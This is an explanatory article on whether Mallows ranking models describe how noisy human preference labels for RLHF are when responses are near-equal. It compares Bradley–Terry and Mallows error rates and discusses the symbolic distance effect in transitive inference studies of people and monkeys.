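# Do Mallows ranking models predict how noisy human preference labels are for near-equal responses?

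## What are preference labels, and what does it mean for them to be noisy?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. Companies that build large language models collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels and use them to train the models to give answers people like. Annotators often contradict one another, and they also contradict themselves. We would expect this to happen most when the two responses are about equally good. The Mallows model makes this expectation precise. It is a statistical model of noisy rankings in which neighbouring items swap places more often than distant ones. Whether it fits preference labels depends on what counts as an error in a label and what it means for two responses to be close.

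### How choices become scores

Developers use preference labels to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. They first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels on pairs of responses and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a single score. Finally, they have the language model write new responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers also train the model using the results of that check. Preference labels cover style and other qualities that nobody can write a test for. Some teams skip the reward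 model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, to train the language model directly on the preference labels.

An annotator typically sees a prompt with two responses. The form may offer five options, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", or eight options with no tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a single bit before training. A slight preference then looks the same as a strong one. The chosen response only has to be preferred to the other, so they may both be wrong.

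Some preference labels come from rankings of more than two responses. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them between four and nine responses to rank for each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The pairs from one ranking are far from independent. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, so the team kept the pairs from each prompt together during training. A ranking also rules out cycles, because an annotator who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C, even if she never compared them directly. Separate comparisons of two responses can produce cycles. This difference matters because the Mallows model describes whole rankings.

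Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to work by Zermelo on chess in 1928, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, the chance becomes

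P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. For each label, training tries to reduce the loss

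loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 1.0, and so gives A a 73.1% chance of being chosen. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log(0.731), or 0.31. If she chose B, the loss is −log(0.269), or 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together.

If 100 annotators judge this pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when the score difference is almost exactly 1. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows and never reaches a minimum. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore estimate the size of a quality gap, the difference between two responses on the underlying quality scale, only from how often labels contradict each other. Few pairs receive 100 labels, so a reward model has to pool evidence from many similar pairs, but the same reasoning applies. If people's errors follow a different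 rule from Bradley–Terry, the fitted scores will be inaccurate even with unlimited data.

### Error, disagreement and inconsistency

Researchers use the word "noise" for three different things here, and the numbers they report are not interchangeable.

In the strictest sense, a preference label is noisy when it contradicts the true order of the two responses. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, call a label noisy when it contradicts a "gold" reward model, a scorer that they assume to be correct. They put the share of noisy pairs in typical training data at 20–40%. In their experiments, they added noise artificially. One method flipped every label with the same fixed probability. Another drew each label from a Bradley–Terry formula, so that flips were common when the gold scores were close and rare when they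 were far apart. Real annotators could resemble either method or a mixture. This definition of noise requires a true order, which is easy to establish when only one response solves an equation, but much harder for two poems.

Two annotators can also disagree without either being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair, and concluded that most disagreements came from individual taste, not mistakes. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and readers differ in how much they want to read. Developers often take a majority vote before training, which treats the minority as mistaken.

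Labels are inconsistent when the same person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They had written the prompts themselves, for their own use, so differences of taste between people cannot explain the result. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs where they had first called one response "much better", and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". We would expect a difference in this direction if labels are noisier for closer responses, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changed answers may be ties rather than reversals.

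Some inconsistency may mean that the annotator had no preference to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. They call such cases "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers people give to questions on which they hold no opinion. They distinguish these from preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can be read as balanced or as evasive. Of 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to identical content, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. We can infer little about preference labels in general from these proportions, because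 the cases were selected for inconsistency and involve ratings of single responses. But non-attitudes can also affect comparisons, since an annotator who must choose between two near-equal responses will produce a label even without caring which one wins. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better.

Disagreement between judges is easily mistaken for error. Gao and colleagues report that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy, and credit the figure to Zheng and colleagues. But Zheng and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), measured how often two human judges agreed with each other. On the first turn of each conversation, the judges agreed 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. Most of the judges were graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues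 counted as experts, not crowd workers.

### From error to agreement

The two rates are related, and under simple assumptions the relation is exact. Suppose a pair has a true order and two annotators each contradict it with probability ε, independently of one another. They agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − ε)², or if both are wrong, which has probability ε². The sum is

P(agree) = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

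| Error rate of each annotator | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 7% | 87% |
| 16% | 73% |
| 33% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% |

When errors are rare, two annotators disagree at nearly twice the error rate, because either one can cause a disagreement. As the error rate approaches one half, agreement changes little. Annotators who are right two times out of three agree only slightly more often than people tossing coins.

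Solving the formula for the error rate gives about 11% for the 81% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found, well below the 19% disagreement rate. The 63% figure can't be converted this way because ties add a third possible answer. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would correspond to an error rate of about 16%. A separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time, which would correspond to about 13%.

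These conversions are accurate only if their assumptions hold, and errors may not be independent. If both annotators favor confident prose, they will choose the same bad answers and agree while wrong. Two annotators who each err on 33% of pairs would agree 100% of the time if they always erred on the same pairs. Differences of taste, by contrast, lower agreement even when neither annotator has made an error. An agreement rate alone cannot separate these effects.

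A dataset's agreement rate is an average over easy and hard pairs, so it doesn't show how noisy the labels are for near-equal pairs. If annotators err 33% of the time on half the pairs and 7% of the time on the other half, overall agreement is 71%, the same as if they erred 17.3% of the time on every pair. OpenAI's 72.6% is therefore compatible with noise that is spread evenly and with noise that is mostly in the near-equal pairs. Distinguishing between these requires grouping the pairs by how close the responses are and measuring agreement within each group.

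### Two ways of being close

Two responses can be close in rank or close in quality. Rank distance is the number of places between them in an ordered list, so neighbours are at distance 1. The quality gap is the difference between their scores. Suppose four responses to one prompt have true scores of 3.0, 2.9, 0.4 and 0.3 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The first and second are neighbours with a quality gap of 0.1, and the second and third are neighbours with a gap of 2.5. The Bradley–Terry model predicts error rates of about 48% for the first pair and 8% for the second. The Mallows model uses only the places in the list, so it predicts the same error rate for both pairs.

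Responses can also be far apart in rank but close in quality. For example, nine responses from one language model might be almost interchangeable, with each scoring just 0.05 above the next. The best and worst would be eight places apart, but the quality gap between them would be only 0.4, giving a Bradley–Terry error rate of 40%.

Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the rank distance between them is always 1, whether they are nearly identical or one of them is gibberish. To apply the Mallows model to such a pair, one has to assume a longer ranked list that the annotator never saw, perhaps of all the responses the language model might have written, and place the two responses in it.

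Labels on close pairs are widely known to be less reliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, notes that labels may become "noisy and expensive" if the pairs are too similar. The open question is whether the error rate falls with distance as the Mallows model predicts, and what that would imply for near-equal pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate rises towards 50% as the quality gap approaches zero, so a label on such a pair carries almost no information about which response is better. Under the Mallows model, all pairs of responses adjacent in the ranking have the same error rate, which can be well below 50%; if it were 33%, a label would still be right about twice as often as wrong.

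## How does the Mallows model produce errors that depend on distance?

The Mallows model gives a probability to every possible ranking of a set of items. The error rate for a pair is the total probability of the rankings that put the pair in the wrong order. When the model's one noise parameter, the dispersion parameter φ, is 0.5, items next to each other in the correct ranking have an error rate of 33%.

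### A probability for every ranking

The statistician Colin Mallows published the model in 1957. It is sometimes called the normal distribution of rankings, because it has a centre and a spread. The centre is one particular order of the items, the central ranking. The spread is φ, a number from 0 to 1. The probability of any ranking is

P(ranking) = φ^d / Z

Here d is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that a ranking orders differently from the central ranking. If the central ranking is A, B, C, D, then B, A, D, C has a distance of 2 because it swaps A with B and C with D. D, C, B, A reverses all six pairs, so its distance is 6. Each extra reversed pair multiplies the ranking's probability by φ.

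Z is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For m items, Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, give it as

Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1))

With three items and φ = 0.5, Z is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75, or 2.625. The six possible rankings then have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Reversed pairs (d) | φ^d | Probability |
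|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 8/21 (38.1%) |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 4/21 (19.0%) |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.5 | 4/21 (19.0%) |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.25 | 2/21 (9.5%) |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.25 | 2/21 (9.5%) |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.125 | 1/21 (4.8%) |

If φ were 0, the central ranking would have probability 1, and if φ were 1, each of the six rankings would have probability 1/6.

The error rate for each pair is the sum of the probabilities in this table for the rankings that reverse it. B stands ahead of A in three rankings, with probabilities of 4/21, 2/21 and 1/21, so the error rate for these neighbours is 7/21, or 33.3%. C stands ahead of A in the last three rankings, which gives an error rate of 5/21, or 23.8%. The model therefore reverses A and C, which are two places apart in the central ranking, less often than A and B.

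### The error rate at each distance

Ten items have 3.6 million rankings, so adding them up soon becomes impractical. Mallows found a formula that avoids it, and Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi (2014), in *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models*, restate it. For φ between 0 and 1, two items at rank distance k keep their central order with probability

(k + 1) / (1 − φ^(k+1)) − k / (1 − φ^k)

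The error rate is 1 minus this. For neighbours, k is 1 and the error rate simplifies to φ/(1 + φ).

| Rank distance | Error rate, φ = 0.2 | Error rate, φ = 0.5 | Error rate, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 23.8% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 16.2% | 37.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 6.6% | 30.5% |

The single parameter φ determines both the error rate for neighbouring items and how quickly the error rate falls with distance. No value of φ would fit a dataset in which neighbours have an error rate of 44% and items five places apart have an error rate of 1%.

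Neighbours always have the highest error rate, φ/(1 + φ). Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that every other pair has a lower rate, so at φ = 0.5 no pair has an error rate between 33.3% and 50%. They use this gap to design an algorithm that finds the best item by requesting one comparison at a time and repeating each until the results show with high confidence which item ranks higher. Under many other models, this could take extremely long for two items of nearly equal quality, but in the Mallows model no pair has an error rate that close to 50%.

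The number of items does not appear in the formula. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, explain why by building a ranking one item at a time, in the order of the central ranking. Each new item starts at the bottom and may climb, and each place is φ times as likely as the one below it. At φ = 0.5, B stays below A with probability 2/3 and climbs above it with probability 1/3. C then stays at the bottom with probability 4/7, climbs one place with probability 2/7, and goes to the top with probability 1/7.

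This gives the error rate for A and C again. If A is ahead of B, C must pass both to get ahead of A, which has probability 1/7. If B is ahead of A, C only has to pass A, which has probability 3/7. The total is 2/3 × 1/7 + 1/3 × 3/7, or 5/21. Adding D doesn't change the relative order of A, B and C, wherever D lands. Building the list from the bottom of the central ranking upwards shows the same for items added at the top.

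Adding an item between two others lowers their error rate because it increases their rank distance. When φ is 0.5, two almost identical responses that are adjacent in the ranking have an error rate of 33.3%. If a third, equally similar response ranks between them, the rate falls to 23.8%, although the original two are exactly as hard to tell apart as before.

We also can't assume that φ stays the same when the list gets longer. At φ = 0.5, the average ranking reverses 30% of pairs when there are three items, 16% when there are ten, and 2% when there are a hundred, because a long list consists mostly of pairs that are far apart. In rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify charts and stages of the Tour de France, Boehmer and colleagues found that a related measure of disagreement stayed roughly constant as the lists grew. To fit the Spotify charts, φ has to rise from about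 0.6 for lists of 50 to 60 songs to about 0.8 for lists of 160, which raises the error rate for neighbours from 37.5% to 44.4%. This is a problem for preference labels, where the longer list is hypothetical, because someone who estimates φ from rankings of nine responses can't simply reuse it for an imagined list of a thousand.

### Throwing away the cycles

The error rate falls with distance even though the model doesn't make distant items easier to compare. An older description of how a person might produce a ranking shows how this can happen. *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (Marden, 2017) calls it the Babington Smith model. A judge compares every pair of items separately. If her answers fit together into a ranking, she reports it. If they contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, she discards all her answers and starts again.

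The general Babington Smith model has a separate probability for each pair of items, so ten items need 45 probabilities. According to *On the Babington Smith Class of Models for Rankings* (Joe and Verducci, 1993), Babington Smith proposed this family in 1950, and Mallows studied simple special cases because the full family seemed too hard to compute with. The simplest case gives every pair the same error rate p, whether the two items are neighbours or at opposite ends of the list. Condorcet had made the same assumption about voters in 1785.

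This case produces exactly the Mallows model. Suppose there are N pairs and a consistent set of answers gets d of them wrong. Its probability on any one attempt is

p^d × (1 − p)^(N−d) = (1 − p)^N × (p / (1 − p))^d

The factor (1 − p)^N is the same for every ranking, so once the judge has discarded the inconsistent sets, the probability of a ranking is proportional to (p / (1 − p))^d. This is the Mallows formula with φ = p / (1 − p). An error rate of p = 1/3 gives φ = 0.5.

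With three items, we can follow every case by hand. Let the central ranking be A, B, C, and let each comparison be right with probability 2/3. There are eight possible sets of answers:

| A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | 8/27 | A, B, C |
| A | C | A | 4/27 | A, C, B |
| B | B | A | 4/27 | B, A, C |
| A | B | C | 4/27 | cycle |
| B | B | C | 2/27 | B, C, A |
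| A | C | C | 2/27 | C, A, B |
| B | C | A | 2/27 | cycle |
| B | C | C | 1/27 | C, B, A |

Three items can form a cycle in only two ways, one in each direction. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) calls such a cycle a circular triad and counts them to measure a judge's consistency. Here the two cycles have probabilities of 4/27 and 2/27, so the judge has to start again with probability 6/27.

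Before she discards anything, she gets A and C right with probability 18/27, or 2/3, the same as for the other pairs. Discarding the more common cycle removes 4 of the 9 parts in which she gets A and C wrong, and discarding the rarer cycle removes 2 of the 18 in which she gets them right. That leaves 16 right and 5 wrong, so the probability that she orders A and C correctly rises to 16/21, or 76.2%.

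A and B, by contrast, are in the right order in the more common cycle and in the wrong order in the rarer one. Discarding the cycles therefore removes 4 of the 18 parts with the right order and 2 of the 9 with the wrong order. That leaves 14 right and 7 wrong, so the share that is right is still 2/3. The same is true of B and C.

The effect grows with distance because reversing two distant items forces other errors. Suppose the central ranking is A, B, C, D, E and the judge wrongly puts E ahead of A. She must then also put B ahead of A or E ahead of B, since otherwise she would have A ahead of B, B ahead of E and E ahead of A, which no ranking allows. C and D each require at least one more error for the same reason, so a ranking that reverses two items at rank distance k must reverse at least k pairs in total. Reversing two neighbours can take just one error. In an isolated comparison, reversing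 a pair is one error, however far apart the items are.

No one ranks long lists this way. At φ = 0.5, the judge's answers are consistent on 78% of attempts with three items and 43% with four. With nine items, the largest number that OpenAI gave its contractors to rank, she would succeed about once in 15,000 attempts. Braverman and Mossel (2018), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, show that the probability of success shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of items. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, call the Mallows model "somewhat unrealistic" and attribute its popularity partly to the convenience of having one noise parameter.

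But the model doesn't require the judge to discard anything. The item-by-item method, in which each new item climbs from the bottom, gives the same probabilities and never produces a cycle. Both procedures require the answers to form a ranking. An annotator who sorts nine responses into order meets that requirement however she does it, so the unrealistic assumption of repeated attempts is not in itself a reason to reject the model for her rankings.

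### When there are only two items

With two items, the judge makes only one comparison, which can't contain a cycle, so the judge never has to start again. Z is 1 + φ, and the error rate is φ/(1 + φ), or 33.3% at φ = 0.5, regardless of the quality gap between the items.

Marden warns that the probability used in the Babington Smith construction applies "if that comparison is the whole experiment". The probability that the same item comes out ahead in a completed ranking is generally different. The decline with distance in the Mallows model applies to completed rankings, while most preference labels come from isolated comparisons, in which the annotator judges one pair without having to fit it into a ranking.

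With ten items and φ = 0.5, the Mallows model puts the best item first 50% of the time. If a judge instead makes separate comparisons with the matching error rate of 1/3 and keeps all her answers, even when they form cycles, the best item beats all nine others only 2.6% of the time. Elkind and Shah study a version of the model that keeps cycles in this way, with independent comparisons and the same error rate at every distance.

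People who make isolated comparisons do produce cycles. In *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data*, Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017) analysed an experiment with 12 synthetic sounds, made from motion-tracking data of a cellist drawing a bow. Each of 46 listeners heard 30 pairs and chose the sound in each pair that suggested more human movement. Thirty-seven of them gave answers that could not all fit one ranking. The listeners found the sounds unfamiliar and had to choose even when they were unsure, so the share might well be lower for easier material. Pokharel and colleagues review several studies that also found frequent cycles in the choices of language models acting as judges.

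Isolated comparisons can still produce a distance effect if we suppose that the annotator has a ranking in her head. In Crispino and colleagues' model, each listener has a private ranking of all 12 sounds, and these rankings vary around a consensus ranking according to the Mallows model. When she hears a pair, she answers from her private ranking but sometimes misreports it. She misreports every pair at the same rate in one version of the model, and more often when the sounds are similar in another.

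Suppose φ is 0.5 and a listener misreports 10% of the time. Her answers contradict the consensus for 36.7% of neighbouring pairs and 15.3% of pairs five places apart, so the rate still falls with distance, but misreporting keeps it from falling below 10%. Most of these contradictions are differences of taste, because her private ranking differs from the consensus. If she heard the same pair twice, only misreporting could make her answers differ, because her private ranking would stay the same.

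This assumption is easier to accept for 12 sounds that a listener hears repeatedly than for two responses to a prompt that an annotator has never seen. The annotator may still have general standards, such as accuracy or length, that place any response on some scale. But then the scale would explain why distant responses are easier to compare, without the Mallows model.

### A second version, with easier comparisons at a distance

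Mallows also considered a version in which distant items really are easier to compare. Marden gives his general formula for the probability that an isolated comparison is correct, which is simplest to read in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of being right:

log-odds of a correct comparison = a + b × k

As before, k is the rank distance. If b is zero, the error rate is the same for every pair, and discarding the cycles gives the model described so far, which statisticians call the Mallows φ model. If a is zero and b is positive, each extra place of distance multiplies the odds of being right by the same factor. This is the Mallows θ model, which is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model whose scores fall in equal steps from each item to the next.

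In the next table, both models have the same error rate of 1/3 for an isolated comparison of neighbours. In the θ model, the odds of being right are then 2 to 1 for neighbours and double with each further step, to 4 to 1 at distance 2 and 8 to 1 at distance 3.

| Rank distance | φ model, isolated comparison | φ model, completed ranking | θ model, isolated comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
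| 2 | 33.3% | 23.8% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 16.2% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 6.6% | 3.0% |

The second and third columns of error rates look alike but have different causes. An experimenter who saw only completed rankings would find it hard to tell whether distant items were easier to compare or whether the need for a consistent ranking had removed the errors. Testing pairs in isolation would separate the two explanations, because only the θ model's error rate falls with distance in isolated comparisons.

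If the judge in the θ model also has to produce a ranking, discarding cycles lowers the error rates further. With three items, the rate falls from 20% to 13.5% for the outer pair and from 33.3% to 29.7% for neighbours. The error rate for neighbours then depends on how many items are in the list, unlike in the φ model.

The completed rankings of the θ model follow a formula like the original one, with Spearman distance in place of Kendall tau. Spearman distance is found by squaring the number of places each item has moved from its position in the central ranking, then adding up the squares. Swapping two neighbours gives a Spearman distance of 1² + 1² = 2 and a Kendall tau distance of 1. Reversing three neighbouring items gives a Spearman distance of 2² + 0² + 2² = 8 and a Kendall tau distance of 3. Spearman distance therefore penalises long moves more heavily. It is also harder to compute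 with, because Z no longer factors into a simple product and requires adding up a term for every possible ranking. *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) describes this sum as infeasible beyond about 11 items.

*MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adapts both versions for training language models on preference labels. It lets φ vary by prompt, since people agree more about the answer to 1 + 1 than about the best American city to live in. It uses the error rates of completed rankings for the φ model and those of isolated comparisons for the θ model, so errors fall with distance in both formulas. The φ version therefore needs the assumption that the annotator takes her answer from a longer ranking.

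They also replace the rank distance with a continuous quantity calculated from the language model's own probabilities, so distances can be smaller than one place, unlike in the original Mallows model. In the θ formula, the error rate rises smoothly to 50% as the distance approaches zero. In the φ formula with φ = 0.5, it rises only to 44.3%, then jumps to 55.7% when the two responses change places.

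## What is the symbolic distance effect, and does the Mallows model explain it?

The symbolic distance effect is the finding that people and animals compare two items faster and more accurately the further apart the items are in an order they know. The effect appears in isolated comparisons, where the φ version of the Mallows model produces it only if the subject answers from a complete mental ranking. So the model can explain the effect only if people build complete rankings even when they see just pairs. A 2026 experiment suggests that they often do. The distance effect alone is much weaker evidence that they do, because many other models also produce it.

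### From digits to learned lists

In an early demonstration of the effect, *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, Moyer and Landauer (1967) asked how people decide which of two digits is larger. People might remember the answer for every pair, count from one digit to the other, or compare digits the way they compare lengths. The psychologist Keith Holyoak recounts that people decided faster when the difference was large. Memorised answers don't obviously explain this, and counting should take longer across a wide gap. Adults hardly ever get such questions wrong, so the effect shows up in their response times. The Mallows model gives only the probability of each choice, so it can't account for this experiment.

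Errors become common when the order is new to the subject. In a transitive inference task, an experimenter assigns seven arbitrary pictures a hidden order, A to G, then shows the subject neighbouring pairs and rewards her for picking the earlier item. She is later tested on pairs that never appeared together in training, such as B and D. In training, A was always rewarded and G never was, but B and D were each the right choice half the time, so someone who had learned only how often each picture was rewarded would have to guess. *Transitive Inference in Humans (Homo sapiens) and Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, by Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, traces the first animal version to McGonigle and Chalmers in 1977, whose squirrel monkeys did about as well as four-year-old children. At least 20 species have since shown some form of the ability.

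In *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance*, Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues (2015) trained three rhesus macaques on a new seven-item list in each session. After 20 blocks of training on neighbouring pairs, the monkeys were still close to chance on the inner ones (BC, CD, DE and EF). But they beat chance on unseen pairs as soon as testing began, and did best on BF, the inner pair farthest apart in the list. Nineteen undergraduates showed only a mild distance effect on a similar task. They had learned the neighbouring pairs quickly, probably in part by rote, which left less room for distant pairs to be easier.

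*Learned Representation of Implied Serial Order in Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Munoz, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) reports on two macaques, apparently from the same three, that learned 141 lists between them. Their average accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as they learned each list. Accuracy was lowest for adjacent items and rose with the distance between the items. Distance explained 38% of the variation in one monkey's accuracy and 37% in the other's. Response times fell only slightly, from 233 milliseconds for adjacent items to 226 for the two ends of the list.

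People show the effect after very little training. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*, told participants that eight pictures stood for films and showed them bars representing ticket sales. Each participant saw eight of the 28 possible pairs, four times each, and then judged all 28 pairs ten times without feedback. Across 77 participants, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points for each extra place between the two films in the ranking. It also rose with distance for pairs that participants had never seen together.

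### A Mallows model of the learner

Mannella and Pezzulo (2024), in *Transitive inference as probabilistic preference learning*, treat the subject as learning a one-parameter Mallows model from the pairs she sees. According to the description of their code on Ecosyste.ms, the work has three simulations. In the first, a model that has already learned the list makes choices that reproduce the distance effect and the serial position effect, which is better performance on items near the ends of a list. In the second, the model forms candidate rankings as it learns and merges them when a connecting pair appears. For example, after learning A > B > C and D > E > F separately, it can use C > D to infer B > E. The third compares recordings from the prefrontal cortex with the activity of neural networks that imitate the Mallows model.

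The distance effect follows from the Mallows model's pairwise formula. At φ = 0.5, a subject who draws a ranking from the model and answers from it will be right 66.7% of the time for neighbours and 96.0% for items six places apart. Accuracy rises with distance for every φ between 0 and 1, so a simulation that shows this rise doesn't test the model. A real test would estimate φ from subjects' choices and check whether that one value predicts their accuracy at every distance.

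### Do the ends of the list do better?

The serial position effect is a better test, because researchers measure it in two ways and the Mallows model treats them differently. Under Kendall tau distance, accuracy for a pair depends only on rank distance. A and B are therefore exactly as hard to tell apart as C and D. But if we average each item's accuracy over all its partners, the ends come out ahead. In a seven-item list at φ = 0.5, the averages are:

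| Item | Average distance to its partners | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A or G | 3.5 | 84.3% |
| B or F | 2.7 | 79.4% |
| C or E | 2.2 | 76.5% |
| D | 2.0 | 75.6% |

A is paired with items up to six places away, while D is paired with items at most three places away. The end advantage in these averages therefore comes from the distance effect, and any model in which accuracy rises with distance would produce it.

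Real subjects also do better on neighbouring pairs at the ends. Paul, Segreti and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences in learning and decision-making*, taught 83 students a six-item order by trial and error. In the last block of training, the students were more accurate on A > B and E > F than on the three pairs between them. All five pairs are at distance 1, so the Mallows model with Kendall tau distance predicts equal accuracy on them. One simple explanation is that A is always the right choice in training and F is always the wrong one, so a student can answer the end pairs without knowing the order.

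Mallows models can use distances other than Kendall tau, and *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) develops methods for a wider family of them. Spearman distance makes the fit worse. With four items, if swapping two neighbours halves a ranking's probability, the model predicts 71.2% accuracy on the end pairs and 73.5% on the middle pair. Adding up the number of places each item moves, without squaring them as Spearman distance does, can favour the end pairs, but only slightly. If swapping two neighbours makes a ranking one-fifth as likely, the predicted accuracy is 81.0% on the end pairs and 80.1% on the middle pair.

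The animal results are less uniform. In *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques* (Jensen, Altschul and colleagues, 2013), three monkeys learned nine-item lists in which every pair appeared equally often, so they were never trained on neighbouring items alone. The spacing between items, inferred from the monkeys' errors, was even along the whole list, which agrees with the Kendall version of the model. Munoz and colleagues, however, saw better performance on pairs containing the first or last item. They also recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex, most of which responded more to a pair's position in the list than to the distance between its items. The model has no role for position, so something else must account for the extra accuracy at the ends.

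### Noisy positions on a line

Instead of using rankings, the main alternative assumes that each item has a position on a mental line and that the subject remembers it imprecisely. To compare two items, she recalls a position for each and picks the higher. The positions she might recall for nearby items overlap, so she sometimes gets their order wrong. The 2013 study by Jensen and colleagues used this idea with normally distributed errors that had the same spread for every item.

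The next table compares this model with the Mallows model and a Bradley–Terry model whose scores fall in equal steps. All three have the same accuracy for neighbouring items.

| Rank distance | Mallows model, φ = 0.5 | Noisy positions | Bradley–Terry, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 89.5% | 95.8% | 94.1% |
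| 5 | 93.4% | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| 6 | 96.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% |

Accuracy rises more slowly with distance under the Mallows model than under a model with noisy positions, and a large experiment could detect the difference if nothing else affected accuracy. But subjects also have lapses, which lower accuracy on distant pairs, and some memorise the neighbouring pairs they trained on, which raises accuracy on those pairs. Either would flatten the curve and make noisy positions look more like a Mallows model.

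In 2015, Jensen and colleagues turned the idea into a learning algorithm called betasort. It represents each item's position between 0 and 1 with a beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to that range, with two parameters, U and L. The average position is U / (U + L), and the curve narrows as U and L grow. To choose between two items, betasort draws a random position from each item's curve and chooses the item with the higher position. With a small probability, called the lapse rate, it guesses instead.

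After a correct choice, all the curves narrow around their current positions. After a mistake, betasort also moves items that were not on the screen. If it wrongly picks E over C, it moves C up and E down, pushes A and B towards the top and F and G towards the bottom, and leaves D where it is with a narrower curve. This is how training on neighbours spreads out the whole list. Betasort also accounts for better performance at the ends of the list. For the same total of U and L, a curve centred at 0.9 is 60% as wide as one centred at 0.5, so the curves of items near the ends overlap less.

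The same study fitted betasort and two other learning algorithms to the subjects' choices. Betasort did best, and Q-learning, which tracks how often each picture was rewarded, did worst. Betasort's accuracy differed significantly from the monkeys' on 5 of the 21 pairs, and Q-learning's on 9. For the students, the counts were 9 and 13. Betasort has therefore passed a stricter test than reproducing the shape of the effect, although it was still wrong about many individual pairs. The comparison did not include the Mallows model.

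Several other models produce a distance effect too:

- **Learned scores.** Graham and Spitzer (2025), in *Asymmetric learning and adaptability to changes in relational structure during transitive inference*, had participants learn which of seven objects was more "cnarcy", a made-up word. In their model, each result changes the scores of the two objects, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The best-fitting version initially raised winners more than it lowered losers. The learned scores need not be evenly spaced, so some neighbours can be easier than others.
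- **Least squares.** Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, apply ordinary least-squares estimation to the task. If the scores must put the winner of every trained pair one unit above the loser, they fall in equal steps, and B ends up two units above D without any training on that pair.
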